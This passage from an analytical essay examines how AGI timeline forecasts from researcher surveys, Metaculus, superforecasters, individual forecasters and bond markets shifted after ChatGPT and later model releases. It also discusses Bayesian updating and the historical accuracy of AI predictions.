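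ChatGPT is a much more plausible cause of the shift in the researcher survey than of the shift on Metaculus. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* takes the 13-year shift to show that AI researchers were as surprised as everyone else by the success of ChatGPT and other language models. The survey supports the claim that they were surprised, but it doesn't show what surprised them. Grace and colleagues list these events between the two waves: ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, two versions of Claude, two widely signed open letters about AI safety, and the first serious moves toward regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The data can't distinguish, for example, a researcher who changed her forecast in December 2022 from one who changed it in April 2023.

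The surveys also don't follow the same people over time. The 2022 wave drew on two conferences, and AI Impacts widened the 2023 wave to six publication venues. Grace and colleagues found that the wider pool had no notable effect on opinion, so the choice of whom to invite probably doesn't explain the change in forecasts. Even the 2023 respondents who got the question form that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years that the 2022 respondents gave on both forms combined.

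The other forecasts in the survey moved by very different amounts:

| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years earlier |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |
| 50% chance for 32 separate tasks, on average | – | – | 1 year earlier |

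The dates for specific tasks moved by only a year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers had learned from ChatGPT that AI was well ahead of where they thought, one might expect these forecasts to change most, because they concern the near future and include tasks like writing code. But 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs by about 2027, and a year later they expected it by 2025.

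The FAOL date moved more than the task dates partly because most of the tasks had dates within about ten years, which left less room for them to move. Probability curves also get flatter further into the future, and on a flat curve a small rise in probability moves the 50% date a long way. The FAOL curve is so flat that its date is very unstable. It was about 2138 in the 2016 survey, then moved some 26 years later before moving 48 years earlier. The 48-year change is statistically significant among the people who named years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.005). But a modest change in researchers' probabilities could have produced it, so it would be a mistake to say that they brought automation forward by half a century.

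### The tournament's follow-up questionnaire

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament happened to be well timed for studying ChatGPT's effect on forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI or other possible catastrophes. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT's release, and most of them filled in a questionnaire on the same subjects between that November and the following February.

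Unfortunately, the two sets of questions overlap very little. The only AI-related forecast that Hadshar can compare directly is the chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, which is one way of defining transformative AI. These are the median answers, with the number of people who gave one:

| Group | Tournament, to October 31, 2022 | Questionnaire, November 2022 to February 2023 |
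|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| AI experts only | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

The superforecasters' forecasts hardly changed. The AI experts' median fell by four-fifths, but this was almost certainly not a real reaction to ChatGPT. The first column includes only people who later completed the questionnaire, and few of them had answered this question in the tournament. The AI experts' 25% comes from five people, and at least 18 of the 23 experts in the second column had given no earlier answer to compare.

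Comparing questions that define AGI differently can exaggerate how much forecasts changed. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. In the questionnaire, the same superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The questionnaire defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labor, or that had changed the economy just as profoundly, while the tournament left the decision to Bostrom. The lower figure in the questionnaire therefore doesn't show that the superforecasters had become far more skeptical just as ChatGPT arrived.

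The questionnaire answers were inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years (by the end of 2072). People may have put less thought into the questionnaire because, unlike the tournament, it didn't reward accuracy or have participants work in teams.

Participants also answered questions about funding before and after the tournament. In one, they divided $50 billion among catastrophic risks, assuming nobody was yet spending anything on them. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave AI the largest share before the tournament and the second largest, behind nuclear weapons, afterwards. They had argued with other forecasters for months in between, so ChatGPT may have had nothing to do with the change, but there is no sign here that it alarmed them.

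Some people must have filled in the questionnaire in November, before ChatGPT was released, and others in the weeks after. If the institute kept the date of each answer, comparing the two groups might show whether the release changed expectations. This would be about as close to an experiment as the subject allows, though people who return questionnaires promptly may differ from people who put them off.

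### What individual forecasters said

The forecasting group Samotsvety, whose members have exceptionally good forecasting records, published AGI forecasts in 2022 and again on January 21, 2023. According to 80,000 Hours, the second set predicted AGI considerably earlier than the first. In the second set, the group gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. AGI here meant a system that could pass for human in conversation with a skilled and suspicious questioner.

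Of all the changes in this period, this one is the most likely to have been caused by ChatGPT. The group published its new forecast after ChatGPT's release and seven weeks before GPT-4's. Its definition also depends on conversation, which ChatGPT did better than anything the public had used before. However, the group is small and interested in AI, and it had several months of other news to react to.

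Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI moved from 2050 in 2020 to 2040 by August 2022, before ChatGPT was released that November. Karen Hao reported in February 2020 that OpenAI's staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them already expected it within 15 years.

The most famous change of mind came in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural-network research, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He then suggested 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. By that time he had seen GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT. He has also partly credited PaLM, which could explain why a joke was funny and which Google had announced before ChatGPT's release. Even Hinton may not be able to say how much each system contributed to his change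 of mind.

There is less evidence about the general public. The Sentience Institute surveyed American adults in 2021 and 2023, and the median respondent in 2023 expected sentient AI within five years. Sentience is a different milestone from human-level ability, and two years between surveys is much too long to identify the effect of one product.

### Did investors react?

Andrews and Farboodi looked at what investors did, rather than what people are willing to say in surveys and on forecasting sites. They used an event study, which tests whether prices move unusually around chosen dates. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model, starting with ChatGPT, and examined US government bond yields in the surrounding weeks.

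They chose bonds over shares because a company's share price may rise simply on the expectation that it will make money. The yield on a long-term government bond has no direct connection with AI, but it depends on how investors value money decades from now compared with money today, and transformative AI ought to change that.

Many of the releases came close together, 16 of them in 2025 alone, so one bond price could be reacting to several at once. To untangle them, Andrews and Farboodi modeled each day's change in yield as

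Δy(t) = Σ α(j) + error

Here j is the number of trading days from a release to day t, and is negative when day t comes before the release. The sum covers every release within 30 trading days of day t, and α(j) is the average effect of being j trading days from a release. Adding up α(j) from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after gives the total change in yield associated with a release.

Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how large a total would arise by chance. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times, each time replacing the release dates with random trading days from the same years. Around the real releases, long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. With windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release, the total was larger than chance would usually produce (corrected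 p = 0.04). With 30 days on each side, it wasn't significant by the usual standard (corrected p = 0.13).

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier around the release, as it did for 17 of them, or later, as it did for the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. This is decent evidence that investors were responding to news about AI and not that the timing was a coincidence. The result held when they controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

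The paper by Andrews and Farboodi provides very little evidence about ChatGPT's effect. Its method averages over many releases so that unrelated news cancels out, which isn't possible with a single release. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates twice in the three months around ChatGPT's launch, which would outweigh any plausible effect of a chatbot on bonds. The results change little when any single date is dropped from the analysis. An earlier version of the paper left out ChatGPT because it covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, and it also found that yields fell around those releases.

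The direction of the change is also puzzling. In standard theory, investors have less reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone much richer or to kill them. Either belief should push interest rates up, but rates fell. In a simple version of the theory, this fall would mean that the average release lowered investors' expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the chance they gave to an extreme outcome each year by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these would add up to 1.5 and 3 points. Such declines are hard to believe because the releases seemed to show AI progressing faster than expected.

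Andrews and Farboodi discuss several possible explanations. AI may shift wealth toward people who own shares, and leave the people who buy safe bonds expecting to be poorer. The wealthy save more of what they gain, and some of those savings would go into bonds. Or faster growth might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default didn't move as this would suggest. But in a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

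So investors seem to react to AI releases, and more strongly when a release looks like progress. But nobody can yet infer a date for AGI from a fall in bond yields.

### Was it ChatGPT or something else?

GPT-4 is the strongest alternative to ChatGPT as an explanation for the change in expectations. Between December 9, 2022 and March 24, 2023, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved from October 2027 to around mid-2025. The second reading came ten days after GPT-4's release. The date moved much faster than in any demonstrated change around ChatGPT's release, and GPT-4 scored well on the SAT, one of the question's four tests. The table has no reading from just before March 14, so some of the change may have come in January or February, as people got used to ChatGPT and heard rumors about its successor.

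A change in who responds is a more serious problem for Metaculus than for AI Impacts. The Decoder reports that the number of forecasters on the weakly general question had grown from about 20 to 747 by the time of its 2023 article, more than double the number in April 2022. People who sign up to forecast AI because AI is in the news probably expect more of it than people who signed up earlier.

Media attention overlaps with ChatGPT as an explanation because ChatGPT caused so much of it. If a researcher brought her date forward in 2023 after months of headlines, then ChatGPT influenced her, even if she learned nothing new about what AI could do. In that case the release changed expectations by making people think about a question they had been ignoring. This fits the AI Impacts results quite well, since most respondents had given little thought to when AI would surpass people. It also fits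 the superforecasters in the tournament, who had just spent months thinking about the subject and then barely changed their one comparable answer.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the general shift toward earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power, which they describe as independent methods. But these methods aren't fully independent, because forecasters on Metaculus read the surveys and the models, the people who build models read Metaculus, and all of them saw the same demonstrations in the same months. The agreement between methods makes it more likely that expectations really changed, but it doesn't help identify the cause.

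Even without ChatGPT, OpenAI would presumably have released GPT-4 in 2023, since it had already finished training when ChatGPT came out. Forecasters impressed by GPT-4 would still have changed their dates. I suspect ChatGPT made expectations change a few months earlier and among many more people, but that dates for AGI would have been about the same by the end of 2023 without it. The evidence doesn't rule out a larger effect, particularly on AI researchers.

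### Later swings

Expectations kept moving after 2023, in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks well-known forecasters who have published at least two dates for roughly the same milestone. Most of them moved their dates earlier between about 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a new date moved it earlier.

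The two Metaculus questions followed a similar path from 2025 onward. According to 80,000 Hours, the median for general AI was 2033 in February 2026, up from 2031 a year earlier. By late October it was November 2030. An April 2026 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave a date of April 11, 2028, and by October the date was September 2027.

Swings in the forecasts are hard to match to individual releases. The earlier dates forecast in early 2025 are often attributed to reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024. But FutureSearch groups its forecasts into only four periods, so its first interval runs from about 2023 to early 2025 and includes much besides o1. On Metaculus, the median date for general AI was October 2031 in 2023 and also 2031 in early 2025. If the reasoning models led forecasters there to expect general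 AI sooner, they only offset an earlier shift toward later dates.

The shift to later dates during 2025 can also be explained without a disappointing release. In the invented forecast at the start, three uneventful years pushed the median back by six years, so a two-year delay over one year of waiting is unremarkable. Kokotajlo and Lifland also had another reason, because they say they learned more in 2025 from correcting their model than from watching AI.

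In 2026, forecasts moved to earlier dates despite that automatic delay, so this shift is better evidence that forecasters had learned something. New models contributed to the shift, but the AI Futures Project based its November revision more on METR's investigation of Anthropic than on any one release.

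## How much should a release change a forecast?

Many forecasters moved their dates earlier after OpenAI released ChatGPT or GPT-4. Whether they should have depends on what they had expected beforehand. Bayesian updating is a rule from probability theory for working this out.

This example uses invented numbers. In early November 2022, a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AGI is near, meaning it will arrive by the end of 2040. She thinks there is an 80% chance that some company will release a product like ChatGPT by the end of 2022 if AGI is near, and a 50% chance if it isn't. Then OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

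Out of 100 worlds that fit her beliefs, AGI is near in 30, and 24 of those have the product. AGI is further off in the other 70, and 35 of those have it. She now knows she lives in one of the 59 worlds with the product. AGI is near in 24 of them, so her new probability that AGI is near is 24/59, or about 41%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the event is if AGI is near than if it isn't. Here it is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Her old odds were 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 1.6 gives new odds of 0.69, which is again a probability of 41%.

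Suppose a software developer also starts at 30% but has been using GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's programming interface for months. He already knows roughly what the model can do, so he learns little when it appears on a web page. If his likelihood ratio is 1.05, his probability rises only to 31%.

To see what this does to a date, suppose that both of them had spread another 50 points evenly over the years 2041 to 2080 and kept 20 for later or never:

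| | Chance that AGI is near | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 30% | End of 2056 |
| After it, for the forecaster | 41% | Autumn 2049 |
| After it, for the developer | 31% | Spring 2056 |
| For the forecaster, if no such product had appeared | 15% | Early 2064 |

The same event moves one median by seven years and the other by about seven months, and neither person has made a mistake.

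The likelihood ratio is the weak point because nobody can measure it. With only one history, a forecaster can't count how often a popular chatbot has come shortly before AGI. She has to estimate the ratio by judgment, which is easy to get wrong after a release, when the release looks like an obvious sign of what she already suspected.

### The average update is zero

Before the release, the forecaster gave the product a 59% chance of appearing. If it hadn't appeared, she would have been in one of the other 41 worlds. AGI is near in only six of those, so her probability would have fallen to about 15%. Her probability therefore had a 59% chance of rising by 10.7 points and a 41% chance of falling by 15.4 points. Weighted by their chances, these changes cancel out, so her expected change was zero.

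If a forecaster expected her probability to be higher next month, on average, than it is now, she would already have a reason to raise it.

She can still predict the direction of the change. In the example, an increase is more likely than a decrease, but the decrease would be larger, so the two balance out. The rule applies only to probabilities, not to median dates. The average of her two possible medians, weighted by their chances, is September 2055, more than a year before her starting median. A forecaster can therefore expect her median date to move earlier without contradicting herself.

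### Why wait to be alarmed?

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), an essay published shortly after GPT-4's release, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why people who expect future AI to alarm them aren't alarmed already. He is writing about the risk that AI with the wrong goals destroys humanity, but his reasoning also applies to forecasting dates.

When a company releases a new AI model, many people who had dismissed the danger often try it and begin to worry. This makes sense if the model was better than they expected. But someone who already expects AI to get much better can't reasonably put off worrying until it does.

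One of his examples concerns GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart." Today they put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. But once they had seen a scary smart GPT-6, they would say 50%. If that later judgment is better, their overall estimate today should be 42%.

The inconsistency could also cost him money. Today he would agree to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, even though the ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe. But if GPT-6 does turn out that way, he will think the ticket is worth $50.

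Bayesian updating limits how likely a forecast is to rise sharply. A forecaster's probability today is the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If her probability had more than a 50% chance of doubling, that average would exceed today's figure even if her probability fell to zero in every other case. In general, the chance that a probability will grow x-fold is at most 1/x. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance by 2035 should therefore be at least 80% sure that she will never give it 25%.

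Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the AI arrives. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would justify, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. In 2021 he should have put the chance of ever raising it that much below 50%.

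The latest chatbots gave him a similar feeling. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he first played with a new one. He concluded that his intuition hadn't reflected information he already had.

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence moved much further between 2022 and 2023 than their dates for specific tasks. Perhaps many of them hadn't connected those tasks with high-level machine intelligence until they used a chatbot. The difference could also be due to their flat probability curves, since a small change in probability then moves the date a lot.

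### How well does the argument hold up?

Carlsmith assumes that the later judgment, made close up, is usually the better one, but he gives an exception. A person with a fear of flying will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, and she shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. He says it takes judgment to decide which estimate to trust, and he mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more.

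ChatGPT's raw abilities were close to those of earlier models, so some people who changed their forecasts after its release were probably responding to how natural the conversation felt. That is a less reliable guide to when AGI will arrive than the model's abilities.

Carlsmith also accepts that some people should expect to become more worried. He borrows an example from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in which you are in a boat and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. A mile ahead, you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. You can predict this two-point increase, but not an increase to 50%.

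AI timelines can work the same way. Someone might think that AI will probably keep improving but could stall before it reaches human level. Every year that it doesn't stall should make her a little more confident that AGI is coming, and she can see this in advance.

One reader of the essay questioned whether the evidence before ChatGPT was as clear as it looks now. He recalled that between 2018 and 2021, some people cited the growth of AI training to argue for long timelines. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so they argued that the growth would have to stop and that progress would stall unless AGI came first. The doubling time turned out to be more like six to ten months, which allowed many more years of growth. A forecaster in 2021 could therefore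 have followed the evidence closely and still been surprised later.

The economist Basil Halperin made a more basic objection, that updating in a predictable direction isn't necessarily irrational. Even a perfect Bayesian can take a very long time to learn how a process behaves in the long run, and will keep revising forecasts in the same direction while learning. He cited *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021), a paper on why professional forecasters of American interest rates make errors in the same direction for years.

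Economists had usually concluded that these forecasters used their information badly. Farmer and colleagues simulated forecasters who use it perfectly but don't know how interest rates behave over decades. The simulated forecasters started in 1951 believing that rates probably wouldn't move far, which was sensible after a long history of gold and silver standards. Rates then rose and fell much further than they had before, and the simulated forecasters made the same kinds of errors as the real ones. In a separate test, Farmer and colleagues set the true behavior of rates themselves. The simulated forecasters were still far from the truth after 70 years of data, because quarterly changes contain so little information about the long run.

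AI forecasters have much less data than that, and a new model is more informative about next year than about 2050. Reasonable forecasters who learn slowly could therefore move their dates earlier many times in a row.

But this is a better defense of forecasters who have already revised their forecasts than of those who expect to. An economist who knows what happened afterwards can predict the errors in the interest-rate study, but the pattern wasn't much use to anyone at the time. Farmer and colleagues cite research in which adding forecasters' past revisions to a forecasting model made its predictions of new data worse. A forecaster who has noticed that every release leads her to an earlier date, and who expects the next one to do the same, should move her date earlier now.

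A forecaster can check whether she expects a development by writing down her predictions beforehand. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a response to Carlsmith, lists predictions for the following year or so and notes how to update if they prove wrong. Doing this makes a forecaster choose her likelihood ratios before she knows which way they will move her forecast.

### What a release reveals and what it causes

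This section has so far treated the release as a single piece of news about whether AGI is near. In practice, it can affect a forecast in three ways: people learn what AI can do, they learn how much demand there is for it, and companies change their plans in response.

How much a forecaster learns about capability from a release depends on what she could already see and on what the company chose to release. Shortly before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release that level of ability for many months. A reader of Redwood Research's blog pointed out that GPT-5 might therefore be well behind what OpenAI had internally. Disappointment should usually move a forecast less than an equally large pleasant surprise, because an impressive release proves that an ability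 exists, while a company with an unimpressive release may still have something better.

The demand for ChatGPT surprised even people who knew the model well, including OpenAI's own staff. The developer in the example already knew GPT-3.5 well, but he didn't know that 100 million people would be using ChatGPT within two months. Revenue from customers helps fund larger models, so he might think such demand was 1.3 times as likely if AGI was near as if it wasn't. That would raise his probability from 31% to 37%, several times the change he made for capability.

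User numbers can overstate ChatGPT's economic effect, however, because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a company around it. Sarma and colleagues compare ChatGPT's growth with studies of its effect on work. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Researchers tracking the Danish labor market found almost no effect on the wider economy up to early 2024. Neither result rules out a large effect later; electricity, for example, took decades to raise productivity measurably. But user numbers should count for less in forecasts of economic milestones, such as automating most jobs, than in forecasts of milestones that depend on how much companies can spend on AI.

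Companies' response differs from the other two because it changes the date itself. If a release starts a race, the milestone may arrive sooner.

There is good evidence that ChatGPT prompted OpenAI's rivals and partners to act. Carlsmith notes that Google declared a "Code Red" over AI and that the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced that "the race starts today." Within months, Google released its chatbot Bard and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing.

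It is harder to tell how much of the industry's later spending ChatGPT caused. The hardware used for the largest training runs was growing a bit more than threefold a year before the release, and was still roughly on that trend by mid-2025. If ChatGPT had greatly accelerated investment in training, we might expect a steeper trend. But each threefold increase costs far more than the one before, and investors might not have kept paying without proof that people wanted the product, so the release could have mattered a great deal by keeping the trend going.

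Even without ChatGPT, that proof would probably have come fairly soon, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4. If a similar product would otherwise have started the same race in 2023, ChatGPT's release brought AGI closer by months at most.

Forecasts can also affect the date of a milestone. Sarma and colleagues argue that an optimistic forecast attracts money and talent, which may speed up development, while a pessimistic one may lead people to invest less. Their main example is Moore's Law, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy." It began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then built its technology plans around it, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace.

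An AGI date could work in a similar way if AI companies and their investors treat it as a schedule. The comparison is limited because chipmakers could measure each step along the curve, whereas AI companies don't agree on what AGI is. An alarming forecast can also make itself wrong if governments respond by slowing AI down. After ChatGPT's release, thousands of people signed open letters about AI safety and governments began to consider new rules, so the overall effect could be to speed AI up or to slow it down.

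A forecaster should account for a likely release before it happens. If she thought in early November 2022 that a popular chatbot was likely, she should also have expected rivals to respond, and her forecast should already have included most of the release's effect.

### GPT-5 and a forecast that moved later

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research responded by pushing his dates back. He was forecasting the full automation of AI research and development:

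| Full automation by | His probability in January 2025 | In August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| The start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

In January, Greenblatt had found the case for very fast AI progress that year fairly compelling. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and he thought their larger training runs might begin to produce much better models. This could have led to a time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by August, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days over the longer run, but he thought much of the gain could have been a single jump when OpenAI released o3.

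He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. At that pace, AI would need another four years to reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks. He gave only a 25% chance of that happening by the start of 2028, which would require a doubling every 96 days. Even then, he expected AI to need more than another year, and perhaps two, before it could do all of the engineering in AI research. Automating the rest of the research would add three to 18 months.

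Greenblatt also considered an argument for changing his forecast in the opposite direction. Progress in 2025 had been on or above the long-run trend, which made it less likely that AI progress was about to stall and so strengthened the case for automation by 2033. He decided that this didn't outweigh the lack of a burst of progress.

Bayes' rule shows how strong he thought the evidence was. Going from 25% to 15% implies that he thought what he had seen was about 1.9 times as likely if automation would not come by 2029 as if it would. For 2033 the factor is only about 1.2. He must also have been prepared to raise his forecast a lot if the evidence had pointed the other way. For example, if he had given a very fast 2025 a 30% chance, such a year would have had to raise his 25% to about 48%.

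A reader of the Redwood Research blog asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of one model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to make GPT-5 cheap to run, undercut a competitor's prices, or avoid frightening the public, while it developed better models in private. Greenblatt answered that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5." He used the release as an occasion to write up what he had learned over the whole year.

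Another reader, commenting on Greenblatt's post, drew the opposite conclusion from the same release and shortened his timeline. He argued that a modest step by the leader shows competitors that they can still catch up. Elon Musk's xAI had gone from nothing to a leading model in a few years, and Meta was putting $29 billion into new data centers and offering researchers very high pay. This effect is possible, but Meta was already recruiting heavily before GPT-5 came out, and a run of disappointing releases could just as easily frighten investors away.

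Greenblatt reversed his update within eight months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at perhaps 26%, slightly higher than in January 2025. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both been much better than he expected. He didn't think that alone justified much of an update, since some models are bound to be above the trend. He updated more on the next model, Opus 4.6, because it beat his expectations even after he had seen the other two.

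He had also tried the models on two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. The models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a difficult AI research task, they managed a few days to a little over a week of work, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

These results led him to identify a mistake. He had assumed that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. It now seemed to be around 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. He had realized that companies can train AI more effectively on such tasks, but had overlooked that the AI can also write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them.

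A commenter on the AI Futures Project's spring update questioned whether the new evidence justified such a large change. The commenter calculated that the latest trend would bring the date for month-long tasks forward by only about six months, whereas Greenblatt had brought his median date for full automation forward by about two years. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress, so he was no longer just extending the trend.

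Later evidence has mostly supported the reversal. If it had doubled every 170 days, the time horizon METR first measured for GPT-5 would have reached about 12 hours by September 2026. METR measured about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, released that month, although it had changed its tasks since measuring GPT-5. In early November, Cotra reported that Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. The threshold is twice the fastest rate of progress the company had sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

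The August update therefore moved his forecast in the wrong direction, but that doesn't make the update unreasonable. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a consistent forecaster should have less than a 0.5% chance of making ten round trips between 20% and 30%. By the same method, a forecaster at 25% can have up to about a 50% chance of falling to 15% and then climbing back to 26%, so one such swing is ordinary. Greenblatt erred in how he related METR's tasks to other software work, and a more impressive GPT-5 might have hidden the error for longer.

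## How accurate have dated AI forecasts been?

One forecaster's error is weak evidence about AI forecasting in general, but people have been predicting dates for AI milestones since the 1950s, and many of those dates have now passed. Before 1970, several leading researchers were far too optimistic about how soon machines would match people. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at language and mathematics. Their forecasts for AGI are still unresolved, so those forecasts can only be judged indirectly, from this record.

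### Twenty years from 1960

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the most famous failed forecast. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Writers usually date the remark to 1965, citing a book he published that year. Muehlhauser (2016), who read the originals of many early forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. With either date, the twenty years ended in the 1980s, when machines were still far from being able to do this.

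Simon expected people to keep plenty of jobs where their advantage over machines was greatest, such as manual work in rough surroundings and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI. That reading is generous, because Simon's point about jobs concerned what employers would find worth automating. His claim about what machines could technically do was still wrong.

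The mathematician I. J. Good made several forecasts, and his last date was later than his first. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away rather than the 20 he had guessed in 1959.

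In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine as intelligent as an average person within eight years. Minsky may never have made this well-known forecast. He denied having said it, and the article was careless, calling Alan Turing "Ronald."

Other scientists were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. Of these, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer, 50 years, was longer than in almost any later survey. The 50 years ended in 2022, so about three-fifths of the respondents were too optimistic, though most of them had expected it to take more than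 20 years.

### Is AI always 15 to 25 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tested the suspicion that forecasters always put human-level AI about twenty years away. A forecaster who does this can claim to be working on something relevant, and nobody can prove him wrong during his current career.

Armstrong and Sotala started with a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year by which someone put the chance at 50%, or the median expert's answer if the prediction came from a group. He and Sotala then counted the years between when each prediction was made and the year predicted.

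Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the 33 other predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had not improved the predictions. They found no support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

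The similarity to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. A forecast made in 1965 could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted AI in less than 47 years, so forecasts of long waits were unlikely to be among the failures.

The comparison between experts and others was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for the method behind each prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore counted as experts on one occasion and non-experts on another. Armstrong then redid the analysis by profession:

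| Who made the prediction | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The cluster remains, but it comes mainly from futurists and people who work on AGI. Other AI researchers were almost as likely to put AI more than 75 years away. All of these percentages are based on small samples.

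The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* covers a cleaned-up version of 65 predictions, which excludes duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries. People who made public statements gave dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people did in surveys. MIRI, the research institute that commissioned the original data, has suggested that people who think AI is imminent are more likely to predict it in public. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

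The cleaned data support the old complaint that early predictions were too optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 had a shorter wait for AI than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times. After that, the typical predicted wait hardly changed.

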